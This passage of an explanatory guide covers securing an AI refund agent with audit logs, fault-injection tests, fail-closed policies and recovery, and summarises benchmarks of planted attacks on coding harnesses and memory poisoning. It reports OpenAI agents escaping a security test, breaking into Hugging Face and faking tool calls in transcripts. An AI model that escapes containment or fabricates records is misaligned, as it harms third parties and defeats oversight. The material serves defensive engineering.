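Reference values can be out of date in two ways. If the shop leaves version 4.1 on the approved list after learning of a flaw in it, an attacker can start 4.1 and receive the payment credential. If the shop installs 4.3 before adding its hash, a sound engine gets no credential and refunds stop. For each update, the shop should therefore add the new value, move the servers over, and then remove the old value. The last step is easy to forget because everything works without it. The approved list needs the same protection as the rule file.

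The manufacturer remains a root of trust. Someone who obtained a key that the verifier accepts as belonging to a genuine chip could sign evidence for a machine with no protection. Omega assumes that the hardware works correctly and excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) and denial of service. The shop still relies on the cloud company for physical security because the company owns the building, and the company can always switch the server off.

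Hardware protection may also protect the wrong component. If the shop's order database sits unprotected with the same cloud company, someone there could get a false refund by editing the order, without touching the engine. For this shop, the first priority is a gateway that alone holds the payment credential, followed by operating-system rules around the agent. Hardware-protected memory makes sense once the shop also protects its data from the cloud company, or if its customers demand proof of what is running.

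### Complete mediation

Even an engine that passes every attestation can check only the actions that reach it, so its guarantee does not cover actions that take another route. Complete mediation requires every action to pass through the enforcement point.

Suppose the shop tests a new agent in an environment meant to be isolated from its live systems, but an engineer accidentally leaves open a network route to the real payment service. If the agent also holds a working payment credential, it can issue real refunds over that route. Even an intact policy engine with correct rules can't stop these refunds, because they never pass through the enforcement point.

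The surest way to close the other routes is to leave agents without any credential that the payment service accepts. The shop listed those credentials while building its inventory, so it can now cancel each one that an agent holds and issue a single credential to the gateway. If an agent then finds an unexpected path to the payment service, the service will refuse its requests. Blocking the agent's other network connections is still worthwhile, because some harmful actions, such as posting customer data on a public website, need no credential from the shop.

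Microsoft warns that its toolkit doesn't track the keys an agent holds. An agent that receives an email key for one task may still have it during the next, when it has no reason to send email. Anyone who compromises the agent then can use the key directly. Keys that expire when the task ends shorten this opportunity, and a gateway that never gives the agent keys removes it.

The governance layer's own maintenance jobs are another common exception. They deliver logs and reconcile accounts, often with broad privileges and without policy checks. Oswal and Cadeddu send their own internal agents through the same identity checks, policy engine and kill switch as their customers' agents. They also give internal actions separate names, which the system accepts only from an internal agent's connection. A customer's agent therefore can't gain extra rights by requesting an internal action.

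The shop also has to decide what counts as one action. Microsoft's toolkit can check an agent's request to subscribe to a stream of market data, but not the messages that follow. If the stream starts to deliver old prices, every later decision may use them, even though the subscription was properly approved. A refund tool that accepts a list of 50 orders raises the same problem. If the engine checks only that the agent may call the tool, a single check allows 50 payments. The gateway should therefore split the list and check each refund separately.

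## Keeping records that outsiders can verify

When the gateway splits a list of 50 refunds and checks each one, it makes 50 decisions that somebody may later dispute. A customer may claim that her money never arrived, or an accountant may ask why a $400 refund went out. The policy engine reads the log of these decisions as input, for example to add up earlier refunds on an order, and auditors read it as evidence.

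A gap in the log can lead the engine to allow a refund it should deny, and it can keep an auditor from discovering the mistake. Auditors also need a reason to trust the log, since the company they are auditing wrote it.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary logs make poor evidence because programmers write them to find bugs and decide for themselves what to include. In Tallam's design, every decision produces a record with the same fields: on whose behalf the agent acted, what the engine decided, which rules led to the decision, and whether each enforcement component carried it out. Nobody edits an existing record, so a correction is made by adding a new record that refers to the old one.

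### A hash chain with three records

The shop needs a way to show whether anyone has broken the rule against editing. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the record before it:

hash(i) = H(contents of record i, hash(i−1))

Here are three records with invented hashes:

| Record | Contents | Hash of the record before | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 refund on order 801, allowed | None | 5c1e |
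| 2 | $400 refund on order 802, allowed with approval | 5c1e | a94b |
| 3 | $90 refund on order 803, allowed | a94b | 27d0 |

Suppose someone changes the amount in record 2 from $400 to $40. The record's hash is no longer a94b, but record 3 still contains a94b, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because record 3 then follows record 1, whose hash is 5c1e rather than a94b.

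Deleting record 3 doesn't break the chain of hashes, because record 2 still contains the right hash of record 1 and no later record shows that there was a third. An intruder who can write to the whole log can also hide his edit to record 2 by calculating its new hash and putting that into record 3. If the shop signs every record, he can't do this without the signing key, but the signatures on the remaining records still won't reveal that the last one is missing.

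The shop can solve both problems by signing a statement of the latest record and sending it to someone outside its control, such as its accountant. At 14:00 the statement might read "3 records, latest hash 27d0". If record 3 later disappears, the log ends with a94b, and the accountant can prove that a record is missing. If someone edits record 2 and recalculates the rest, the last hash won't be 27d0. Because the shop signed the statement, it can't claim that the accountant made it up.

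A statement covers only the records that existed when the shop signed it. If the shop makes 20 refunds an hour and sends one statement an hour, someone could delete up to 20 of the newest records undetected. The shop could send an extra statement after every refund above $200, so that the records of the largest refunds are covered sooner.

### What the Five-Plane benchmark measured

Tallam tested a hash chain with and without a signed statement of the latest record. In each of 2,000 trials, Tallam deleted one record at a random position in a log. The chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions and missed only deletions of the last record. With the signed statement, the chain detected all 2,000.

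The 88.2% mostly reflects the length of the test logs. In a log of n records, a random deletion hits the last one with probability 1/n, so a bare chain should catch a share of

1 − 1/n

A bare hash chain misses the deletion of the last record, so a miss rate of 11.8% is about what deleting one record at random would give in logs of eight or nine records. With a thousand records, the same test would catch 99.9% of deletions, although the chain would be no stronger. An intruder who knows how hash chains work won't choose at random. If he always deletes the last record, a bare chain will never catch him.

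The perfect score for the signed statement follows from the design, provided the statement covers the last record. The trials are therefore a good check that the program works as designed, but they provide little evidence about attacks on a real log. Although they are listed as tests of "tamper detection", nobody edited or forged a record during the trials. The program also simulated the agent and the enforcement components, and Tallam doesn't present the results as an evaluation of a full system.

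Tallam names two remaining risks: a stolen signing key and an intruder who stops the signed statements from getting out. The accountant can deal with the second by raising an alarm whenever a statement doesn't arrive on time.

### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

To check one record in a hash chain, an outsider needs every later record up to the latest signed hash. At 480 refunds a day, that can mean 175,200 records by the end of a year, most of them about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an internet standard, is built on such trees.

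For four records, with a, b, c and d as their hashes, the tree is

e = H(a, b)

f = H(c, d)

root = H(e, f)

Suppose a customer has a copy of record 3 and the shop's signed root. To prove that her record is in the log, the shop sends her an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes d and e. She calculates c from her own record, f from c and d, and the root from e and f. If the result matches the signed root, the log includes her record. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 175,200 records needs at most 18 hashes.

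The customer never sees the other records, though she could guess the contents of a short one and test her guess against its hash. The shop can prevent this by adding a random number to each record before hashing it.

An auditor has a different question, which is whether the shop has changed anything since her last visit. Suppose she kept the root of the first four records and the log now has eight. The new root is

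new root = H(root of records 1–4, root of records 5–8)

The shop sends her the root of records 5–8. She combines it with the root she kept and compares the result with the new root. If the shop had changed any of the first four records, the two wouldn't match. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) calls this a consistency proof, because it shows that a new version of a log extends the old one. Logs of other sizes usually need a few more hashes.

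Certificate Transparency uses these proofs to watch the companies that issue website certificates. Browsers rely on certificates to tell a real bank's site from a copy, so a false one could help a thief impersonate the bank. Public logs therefore record certificates and return a signed timestamp for each one. The IETF explains that anyone can monitor the logs for certificates that look wrong. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can also demand an inclusion proof later, and a log's failure to provide one is evidence that it isn't working properly. This makes a false certificate much harder to hide, though it doesn't stop a company from issuing one.

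Whoever runs the log could still show one set of records to the bank and another to everyone else, with valid proofs for both. Laurie, who co-wrote the standard, points out that people can detect this by comparing roots and consistency proofs, but few strangers will do that for a shop's refunds. The shop should name two outsiders, such as its accountant and its bank, send both the same daily root, and ask them to compare what they receive now and then.

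A Merkle tree is useful when many outsiders each want to check a few records, or when they must not see the rest. A shop with one accountant doesn't really need one, because a computer can hash 175,200 short records in about a second and the accountant is allowed to see them all.

### Who holds the keys and the copies

How much an intruder can do to old records depends on what he controls:

| What he controls | What he can do | Who can detect it |
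|---|---|---|
| The log database | Edit or delete records, but not sign new ones | Anyone with the latest signed statement |
| The signing key | Sign false records, but not put them in the log | Anyone who looks for them in the log |
| Both | Rewrite the log from any point and sign it again | Only someone with an earlier statement or copy |
| Both, and every outside copy | The same | Nobody, from the log alone |

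The person tampering with the records may be the operator. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that in their own system, an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite past records and sign them again. The signing service never releases the key, but an operator who can request signatures doesn't need it. A customer who had exported the records before the rewrite could prove that they had changed, but without such a customer, the rewritten log would pass every check.

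The shop should therefore have different administrators for the database and the signing service, and give the agent access to neither. The signing service can also refuse to sign a statement with fewer records than the last one. The accountant, who is outside the shop, needs at least the signed statements. These will show that the log has changed, but only a full copy will show what the old records contained.

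Outsiders must also run the check themselves, because a page on the operator's website can display "verified" whatever the log contains. Oswal and Cadeddu let customers export the records and check them with a separate program, without using the vendor's systems. The customer also has to get the operator's public key from somewhere other than the export, since someone who forged the records could include a false key that matches them.

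A second signature can make records harder to rewrite. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose a receipt for every decision. The agent signs the request and the result, and the enforcement service then signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature, so the service can't invent a request that the agent never made. This protects outsiders only if different parties hold the two keys, and in the shop one company would control both. Kaul and colleagues also assume that nobody has stolen a key and that the receipts go into an append-only log, and they haven't yet published any test results.

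Omega, Bodea and colleagues' system for running many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, instead keeps the log away from the operator by building its entries in the machine's protected memory. Each application has its own log of every tool call and policy decision, and Omega sends the user the relevant part with the result. The user can check through remote attestation that the entries came from a genuine copy of Omega.

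Omega also protects the agents' stored memory against rollback, which means replacing it with an older copy. It numbers each entry using a trusted counter that only goes up, so an older copy would have a number that is too low.

The tested prototype didn't yet include the processor's privilege levels or the measured start-up, two of the protections that make its log believable. The performance results are useful, but they come from a system without these protections.

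Signing can also slow an agent down, because requests queue up if every decision has to wait for its place in the chain. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a faster arrangement, in which the engine saves the record, answers the agent at once and signs a little later. Someone could change the record before it is signed, so the two argue that security staff should decide whether to use this arrangement. The shop handles 20 refunds an hour, so it has no reason to accept the risk. Omega adds its log entries in batches to reduce a similar delay.

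### Unaltered, complete and true

A person who presents a log as evidence may be making any of three claims, and each needs different support.

| Claim | What supports it | Example of what it doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered these records | Hashes, signatures and statements held outside | The shop left out a refund from the start |
| No record is missing | A count from an independent source | Both sources missed the same refund |
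| The records are true | Comparison with the events they describe | The comparison relied on the same false data |

Cryptography can give strong evidence that nobody has altered the records, but only partial evidence that they are complete. A chain with an outside statement shows that nobody has removed a record since the shop wrote it, but a refund that bypassed the gateway was never recorded. The payment service's own count can reveal such a refund, just as it reveals gaps in the session history.

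That count covers only refunds that went through, because the payment service never receives requests that the engine refuses. To prove how many requests its engine refused, the shop needs a count from another source, such as the harness.

A set of valid records can also be incomplete. If the shop exports its March records without the last week, every signature in the file will still be valid. Oswal and Cadeddu say that an export must state which period it covers and whether it is complete, and that the answer must be "no" if the system can't verify that it is. They got this wrong in their own system at first before fixing it.

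Tallam wants auditors to be able to estimate what an agent might have done from an incomplete set of records, without ruling out anything it did. Each record identifies the related ones, so an auditor can tell a missing record from a step that never took place. In 1,000 simulated workflows, the estimate never left out a real action, but an estimate can achieve this by being very broad. By Tallam's definition, the estimate should narrow as more records turn up, but the reported result is that it never shrank. The test therefore doesn't show that extra records make the estimate more precise.

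Cryptography can't establish that a record is true. If the order record contains a false price, the log will preserve it unchanged. An auditor could rerun the decision, as Kaul and colleagues propose, because each receipt identifies the exact versions of the rules that applied. But the rerun would give the same answer, since the engine followed its rules using the false price. To find the error, the auditor has to compare the price with a record kept outside the shop, such as the customer's card payment.

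### Evidence for code that agents write

The shop may also use a coding agent to maintain the gateway or the refund rules. The build records discussed earlier connect a finished program to its source code, but they don't show how an agent came to write that code. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record that ties each change to the agent sessions that produced it. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing programs.

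Suppose an agent changes the refund limit over three sessions. The design would work like this:

1. A collector records each session, including the prompts, the tool calls with their results and the agent's replies. It stores the records where the agent can't change them.
2. When someone commits the change to the shop's code repository, the collector's software signs a statement with the commit's identifier and the hash of each session record. The statement also names the model, the tools, the person responsible and any reviewers.
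3. Before release, a separate gate looks up the statement for that commit. It checks the signature and every hash, then compares the contents with the shop's policy, which might require a human reviewer for any change to refund limits.
4. If the statement is missing or anything fails to match, the gate blocks the release.

On GitHub, the gate in the last step has to report a failure for commits without a statement rather than skip them, because a required check that reports "skipped" counts as passed.

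The records would also be useful after an incident. If a tool turns out to be malicious, the shop can search for sessions that used it and find the commits they affected. Even if the shop has since deleted some session records, for instance to comply with privacy law, the signed statements still list the tools.

Kainan and Hershman state that a valid signature doesn't show that the statement includes every session or that its claims are true. If an engineer runs an agent on a laptop without the collector and copies the code into the repository, that session won't appear. The shop can refuse every commit that lacks a statement, but then it also needs a statement for code that people write themselves. If it exempts such code, an engineer can pass off an agent's work as his own.

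Even a complete session record can contain false information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A hash preserves a faked call just as well as a real one. The shop can detect some fakes by comparing the session record with the tools' own logs.

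Some policies in the design also need a judgement about meaning, such as whether the agent kept to its task. Kainan and Hershman suggest that a language model could read the session records and sign its verdict. The gate would then depend on that model judging accurately and ignoring any instructions hidden in the records.

The paper describes the components and gives sample records, but it doesn't report results from running the system, so there is no evidence yet of how often the collector misses a session or how many good changes the gate would block. A team that wants to try the idea could start with changes to its policy engine and rule files, which get few commits and should already have a person reviewing each one.

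## Testing the chain and responding when a link fails

A log records what the policy engine decided about the requests it received. If nobody has ever sent the engine an altered approval, the log can't show whether it would refuse one. The shop can find out by sending the engine an altered approval in a test environment.

### A test plan for the refund agent

The test environment should be a copy of the real system with invented customers, a payment service in test mode, and credentials that the live payment service rejects. An assessor then takes five steps for each dependency in the inventory:

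1. Write down the fault and the expected result before running anything.
2. Send a valid request and confirm that the refund goes through.
3. Introduce the fault and confirm that it took effect.
4. Send the test request. Record the engine's decision, any alarm, and whatever reached the payment service.
5. Undo the fault and confirm that valid refunds work again.

Here is the plan for three of the refund agent's seven dependencies, with invented results:

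| Dependency | Harmless fault | Expected result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval record | Change the amount in a signed approval from $300 to $400, then request $400 | The engine refuses and an alarm reaches the security team | Refused, with an alarm after 8 seconds |
| Rule file | Add a comment to the file without signing it again | The engine keeps the last signed version and an alarm reaches the administrator | Kept the signed version, but no alarm |
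| Order record | Raise the price on a $300 test order to $400, then request $400 with a valid approval | The engine refuses because the customer's card payment was $300 | Allowed, and the payment service received a request for $400 |

The approval check works. The rule-file check also blocked the change, but an intruder could keep trying without anyone noticing. The order record failed because nothing compares it with the card payment.

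*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) records whether each fault occurred, whether the system detected it, and whether the system responded. A single "pass" or "fail" would hide the difference between a blocked change that raises an alarm and one that doesn't.

### Making sure that the test tests something

An assessor can easily introduce a fault that has no effect and then credit the engine for surviving it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, show how to avoid this. They put ten types of fault into five agent applications, with five inputs for each type. They also ran every input without a fault. A program compared each faulty run with its clean run to confirm that the fault had left the expected trace. When the trace was missing, they repaired the method of introducing the fault instead of dropping the case.

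One of the faults they introduced shows why the comparison matters. It added about 15 seconds to messages between agents, but the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower because the receiving agent's own work varied in length. An assessor who looked only at the total time could have missed the fault.

Timing also matters when testing a check-to-use gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing a fault inside the interval that the design claims to protect. To learn whether anyone can swap the payment tool between check and use, the shop's test program should pause the system after the check and swap the tool before it is used. A swap "about two seconds in" may happen before the check, where even a weak design would catch it.

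The same paper recommends a control test in which the protection should fail. The assessor can switch off the approval check in the test environment and resubmit the altered approval. The refund should now go through. If something else still blocks it, such as a wrong test credential, the earlier refusal wasn't evidence that the approval check works.

Reading the logs afterwards is a poor substitute for these tests. In one of Zhang and colleagues' faults, a safety check recorded "pass" for a request it should have blocked. They showed 25 such runs to each of five language models and asked for the three most likely faults. No model named the right fault in more than one run. Showing three of the models the clean run beside the faulty one didn't help, because a false pass looks the same as a real one. The models were general-purpose and had no special training, so a purpose-built detector might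 do better. But the shop can avoid guessing whether a pass was right by sending a request it knows the engine should deny.

### The verifier that checked nothing for fifty days

Oswal and Cadeddu's idle verifier reported for fifty days that it was ready while it verified nothing. Oswal and Cadeddu also found a catalogue of alerts that no program was evaluating and a readiness check that could never return false. In each case, the system reported good health because it had no evidence of a problem. A disconnected component produces no such evidence, so it looked the same as a working one.

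A health signal must therefore prove that the component has recently done its job. The program that verifies the shop's refund records could do this by reporting how many records it has checked and by rejecting a deliberately bad record every hour.

| State of the verifier | Real records checked in the last hour | Errors in real records | Signal based on errors alone | Signal based on positive proof |
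|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 20 | 0 | Healthy | Healthy |
| Disconnected | 0 | 0 | Healthy | Alarm, because it checked nothing |
| Running, but accepts every record | 20 | 0 | Healthy | Alarm, because it accepted the bad record |

The bad record has to take the same route as real ones to test that route. It can carry a test account number so that nobody mistakes it for a real refund. The record also helps on a quiet night, when a count of zero might only mean that no customer wanted a refund.

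The shop should check separately that the verifier detects the bad record and that an alarm reaches a person. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) makes this distinction because a monitor can detect a problem while a fault in the connecting software keeps the result from having any effect. Updating the agent's framework can introduce such a fault, even if nobody changes the monitor.

Test programs must also be shown to work. The test program for *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limiting how long agents run, reports no results until one test run has finished normally and another has stopped where it should. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes how a misspelt server name in a test's settings could have silently removed one of the test's checks and turned a failure into a pass. None of the 76 checks had this problem, but the test program now looks for it.

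A test with missing evidence should have a third result, separate from "pass" and "fail". *Towards ProofWeave* (2026) uses "indeterminate" for a run that stopped early or left out required evidence. The engine should treat "indeterminate" as a reason to refuse a payment. The assessor should still record it separately from "fail", because a missing log needs a different repair from a broken rule.

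### What HarnessSecurity-Bench measured

The shop also uses a coding agent to maintain its gateway, and the harness around that agent has its own security settings. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such settings help.

The study began with a survey of 40 coding harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed-source, checking each for ten mechanisms, such as network isolation and limits on which files an agent may change. Two researchers and three language models independently rated all 400 pairs of harness and mechanism. They confirmed the mechanism in 205 pairs, found it absent in 83 and couldn't resolve 112. More than half of the closed-source pairs stayed unresolved, compared with 16% of the open-source ones. Testing may therefore be the only way for a buyer to find out what a closed-source product does.

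Users had to switch on 109 of the 205 confirmed mechanisms themselves. However, one of the ten types of mechanism counted is automatic approval, which removes a protection and is safer when off. Without it, users had to switch on 83 of 175, still about half.

Zhu and colleagues then ran 2,500 trials on 23 coding tasks in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2. Each task combined legitimate work with planted attacks, and programs checked afterwards which parts of the work were done and which effects of the attacks occurred. The percentages below are shares of those checks, not of trials, and come from harnesses that could run with the setting both off and on.

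| Setting | Attack success with it off | Attack success with it on | Task success with it off | Task success with it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
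| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |

Network isolation reduced task success by 24.5 percentage points, and read-only mode reduced it by 34.0. Nearly all of the loss came from work that needed the blocked ability. Of the 162 task checks lost to network isolation, 161 required a network connection. A team can avoid much of this loss by using read-only mode for reviews and turning it off for repairs.

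Read-only mode had little room to improve security in this test, since only 10 of 120 attack checks succeeded without it. One succeeded with it. Each setting also had its own tasks and attacks, so the table can't show that network isolation is better than a list of forbidden commands.

Results varied widely between products around these averages. Limits on file locations cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Some attacks succeeded because a permitted tool or command gave another way to reach the protected operation, which is a failure of complete mediation. A setting's name is therefore weak evidence of what it protects. Zhu and colleagues advise repeating the tests whenever a provider changes permissions or how the harness handles tool calls.

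With automatic approval off, a second language model reviewed the requests instead of a person. The 29.2% rate depends on that reviewer, and people who are tired or in a hurry might approve more. It ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex CLI. Still, attack success rose in all six harnesses when automatic approval was on, which is good evidence against using it.

### What one model and built-in attacks can show

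Each comparison changed one setting and kept the model, tasks and attacks the same, so the difference in results is good evidence of what that setting did under those conditions. The percentages may not carry over to other models, because a model that resists planted instructions better would lower the figures both with and without the setting. Several of these harnesses normally run their own company's models, so a Claude Code customer, for example, would usually have a different combination of harness and model from the one tested.

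The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can try something else if network isolation stops the first attempt. The choice of harnesses may make the results look better too, because Zhu and colleagues tested only harnesses with at most one missing or unresolved mechanism.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt after a small number of trials. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each independent trial, then

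chance of no success in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

No attack on Codex CLI succeeded in 20 trials with network isolation. An attack that works 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a 1% success rate with the same confidence, a tester would need about 300 trials in which every attack failed.

The shop's altered-approval test doesn't need 300 repetitions, because a signature check gives the same answer every time. Tests that depend on a model's behavior need many more repetitions than a signature check does.

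### Three responses to a failed check

When a check fails in real use, the system needs a response chosen in advance. Arbaugh and colleagues list three for AEGIS, their secure start-up system: issue a warning and continue, refuse to use the component, or restore a verified copy before using it. They reject the first two for important systems such as network switches, because continuing makes the results untrustworthy and refusing makes the service unavailable. AEGIS instead restores the component and then restarts the machine so all the checks run again.

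An agent performs many kinds of action, and all three responses have a use:

| Response | Suitable actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn and continue | Actions that a person will review or can easily undo | Drafting a reply that an employee reads before sending it |
| Refuse | Actions that move money, delete data or disclose it | Paying a $400 refund when the approval doesn't match |
| Restore a verified copy | Actions that must continue soon and depend on something with a known good version | Processing refunds after the rule file fails its signature check |

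The engine should refuse refunds while it restores the rule file, which may take only seconds. An order record has no fixed version to restore, so a person has to check a suspect record against the card payment. If an approval has been altered, it is safer to ask the supervisor again than to restore it from a copy.

Restoring also requires a copy to restore from. *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process*, by Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues, describes keeping this copy on either a memory card in the machine or a server on the network. If the machine can't reach the copy after several attempts, the owner's policy determines whether it stops or continues in a limited way. When the agent has no valid rule file, the shop could let it answer questions about opening hours but not pay refunds.

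On 18 November 2025, a bad configuration file disrupted the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, for more than two hours (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare stopped its system from producing and spreading the file, inserted an earlier good one by hand and restarted its main traffic software. Its systems now use the last good configuration automatically where they can, which Cloudflare calls failing "stale". Where they can't, a service fails open if running with reduced protection is better than not running, and fails closed otherwise.

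Failing stale is riskier for security rules. If the newest rule file adds a prohibition, someone who damages that file can keep the old, more permissive one in use. The shop should therefore accept the previous file only for a limited time, perhaps an hour, and only if no later version withdrew it.

### What failing closed costs

Restoring a file doesn't help if the whole governance layer is down. If the layer fails closed, all governed work stops. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that the layer therefore has to be as reliable as the most critical agent it governs.

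On 12 June 2025, Google's Service Control, which checks requests to Google's services against policies, crashed around the world after an invalid automatic update, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. The outage affected Gmail and Google Drive, as well as other companies' products, including Spotify. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that it had released the faulty code two weeks earlier, but the code never ran during the gradual release because only a certain policy change could trigger it. A test with a deliberately faulty policy could have found the problem.

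Google promised to make Service Control fail open, according to a copy of its report published by the software company Ventrata. That is sensible for the usage limits that caused the crash, since a customer who briefly exceeds one does little harm, but it would be dangerous for payments. Google's first public notice was also about an hour late, according to the report, because the outage had disabled its status page, which shows why an alarm shouldn't depend on the system it monitors.

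For refunds, the shop can compare the two policies. Let c be the cost of delaying a refund, L the loss from a bad refund, and q the chance that an unchecked refund is bad. Failing closed is cheaper when

q × L > c

Suppose a delay costs $2 in staff time and complaints, and a bad refund costs $200. Failing closed is then cheaper if more than 1% of unchecked refunds would be bad. If the engine is down 0.1% of the time, failing closed delays about 175 of the shop's 175,200 refunds a year, which costs about $350.

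An attacker who can crash the engine can also choose when to do it and how many refunds to request, so q during an attack can't be estimated from ordinary days, when far fewer than 1% of requests may be bad. That low everyday rate seems to favour failing open, but the $350 is a fairly cheap way to remove the incentive to crash the engine.

A compromise is to let small refunds through during an outage, up to a fixed total. The payment service has to enforce the total because the engine is unavailable. With a cap of $1,000, the shop knows it can lose at most that much per outage.

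In some systems, stopping is itself dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* uses a fail-closed default but acknowledges that it can cause failures in time-critical operations. For example, a robot that halts while holding a heavy load may be more dangerous than one that puts the load down first. Such a system needs a safe final action that works without the policy engine. Failing closed also does nothing about violations that monitors don't detect, and the monitors in that paper's evaluation missed 38.7% of violations.

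People need a way to work during an outage too. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a network failure could block the engineers trying to repair the network. The company has built backup routes for authorising access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April 2026. The shop could let two supervisors pay urgent refunds directly from the payment service's website. That route bypasses the engine, so the shop should list it in the inventory and set an alarm for any use of it.

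### Recovering from the root of trust upwards

Research on agents has given recovery little attention. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counts 452 safeguards in the literature it reviews, of which only two concern recovery and another 14 correct damage.

Suppose the shop discovers on 20 June that somebody has altered its policy engine. The last check that it knows was working took place on 10 June. The shop should recover in this order:

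1. **Isolate.** Cut the engine and its agents off from the payment service, stop them, and save a copy of the machines and logs for investigators.
2. **Revoke keys.** Cancel every credential that the affected machines held or could use, including the keys for signing approvals and records.
3. **Rebuild.** Start with the hardware and operating system, then restore the engine, the rules, the settings and tools, and finally the agent's memory. Check each level before starting the next, and issue new keys only to machines that pass.
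4. **Recheck past decisions.** Find out which refunds since 10 June were wrong.

For isolation, the shop can cancel the gateway's credential at the payment service, which works whatever the engine does. It shouldn't rely on the engine's own kill switch, because an altered engine may ignore it. Somebody then has to confirm that everything has stopped, since a program that the agent started may keep running after the agent is stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends an independent check for running programs, waiting tasks and permissions that still work. In an emergency, this check should come after the shutdown so that it doesn't cause a delay.

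The shop should revoke the old keys immediately but wait to issue new ones until it has clean machines. Short-lived credentials make revocation easier because the shop only has to stop renewing them, though a stolen one keeps working until it expires. If a signing key is stolen, anything signed with it since the theft could be forged, so supervisors have to reissue any approvals that haven't been used.

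The rebuild goes upwards because, as in the AEGIS formula, an altered engine's check of a restored rule file would prove nothing.

Recovery copies must be kept out of the agent's reach. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that ordinary backups could repair ordinary damage, but only protected storage survived when an attack also destroyed the backups the agent could reach. Protected copies restored the agent after all eight tested attacks. Each restoration in the main experiment also erased the one legitimate change the researchers had made since the backup, so the shop should expect to redo some work.

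Restoring only part of a system can make files appear to have passed a security check when they haven't. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that a harness may return files to an earlier state but keep the record of a check that only the later version passed. The shop should discard stored verdicts and approvals whenever it restores what they apply to.

Restoring the order database to 10 June would similarly erase ten days of refund records, and customers could receive the same money twice. Before refunds resume, the shop has to add the missing payments from the payment service's list. It should also look up any refund that was in progress when the system stopped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that automatically resending a request with an unknown outcome can cause the kind of incident that recovery is meant to prevent.

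### Why clearing the conversation isn't enough

When an agent misbehaves, clearing its conversation removes the text from the model's context, but it doesn't repair an altered engine or approval record, revoke a stolen key or stop a program that the agent started. If the agent saved the bad instruction as a note, it will read that note in its next conversation. Settings can also survive the clearing, as happened with the Mini Shai-Hulud worm.

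*MemSecBench* (2026) followed planted memories through 24 combinations of memory system, harness and model. On average, 50.3% of cases completed the whole sequence, from saving the memory to the intended harmful effect. The researchers also tested repairs. In 86.3% of the cases with a planted memory, the repair passed the test for removing it, but only 62.5% passed the test for keeping harmless memories.

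Removal can also be less complete than it looks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can restore a deleted memory. If the refund agent saved a false account number and a weekly summary repeated it, deleting the original note leaves the number in the summary.

*memorywire* (2026) scores a repair in a way that takes all of this into account:

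score = harmonic mean of (share of bad entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the bad entries' return

The harmonic mean of two numbers is zero if either is zero, so a repair scores zero if it removes no bad entries, as when it does nothing, or if it keeps no useful memory, as when it wipes everything. If a repair removes 90% of the bad entries and keeps 60% of the useful memory, the harmonic mean is 0.72. With a resistance of 0.95, the repair scores 0.72 × 0.95, or about 0.68.

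Scanning the content of memories scored only 0.036 in the paper's test with 30 planted entries. The scanner looked for suspicious commands and leaked secrets, but the entries were plausible false statements. Tracing where each memory came from and restoring an earlier version worked better. Neither helped when a bad instruction sat inside an otherwise useful memory from a trusted source. A person has to resolve such entries, and the agent shouldn't use them until then.

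### Rechecking past decisions

At 480 refunds a day, the altered engine handled about 4,800 between 10 and 20 June. If the shop had relied on a verifier that was idle for fifty days, the number would have been 24,000. Each of these decisions may have been right, but the shop can no longer treat the engine's output as evidence of that.

The rebuilt engine can rerun most of them automatically. It should use the rules that applied at the time, because a refund that was correct on 12 June may break a rule the shop introduced on 18 June. Oswal and Cadeddu make this possible by keeping every version of their definitions and noting in each record which version applied. The shop should take the inputs from outside copies where it can, such as the accountant's copy of the log and the payment service's list, since whoever altered the engine may have altered its records too.

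| Result of the rerun | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Same answer, with inputs confirmed from outside | Accepts the decision |
| Allowed then, denied now | Investigates, and tries to recover the money |
| Denied then, allowed now | Pays the customer and apologises |
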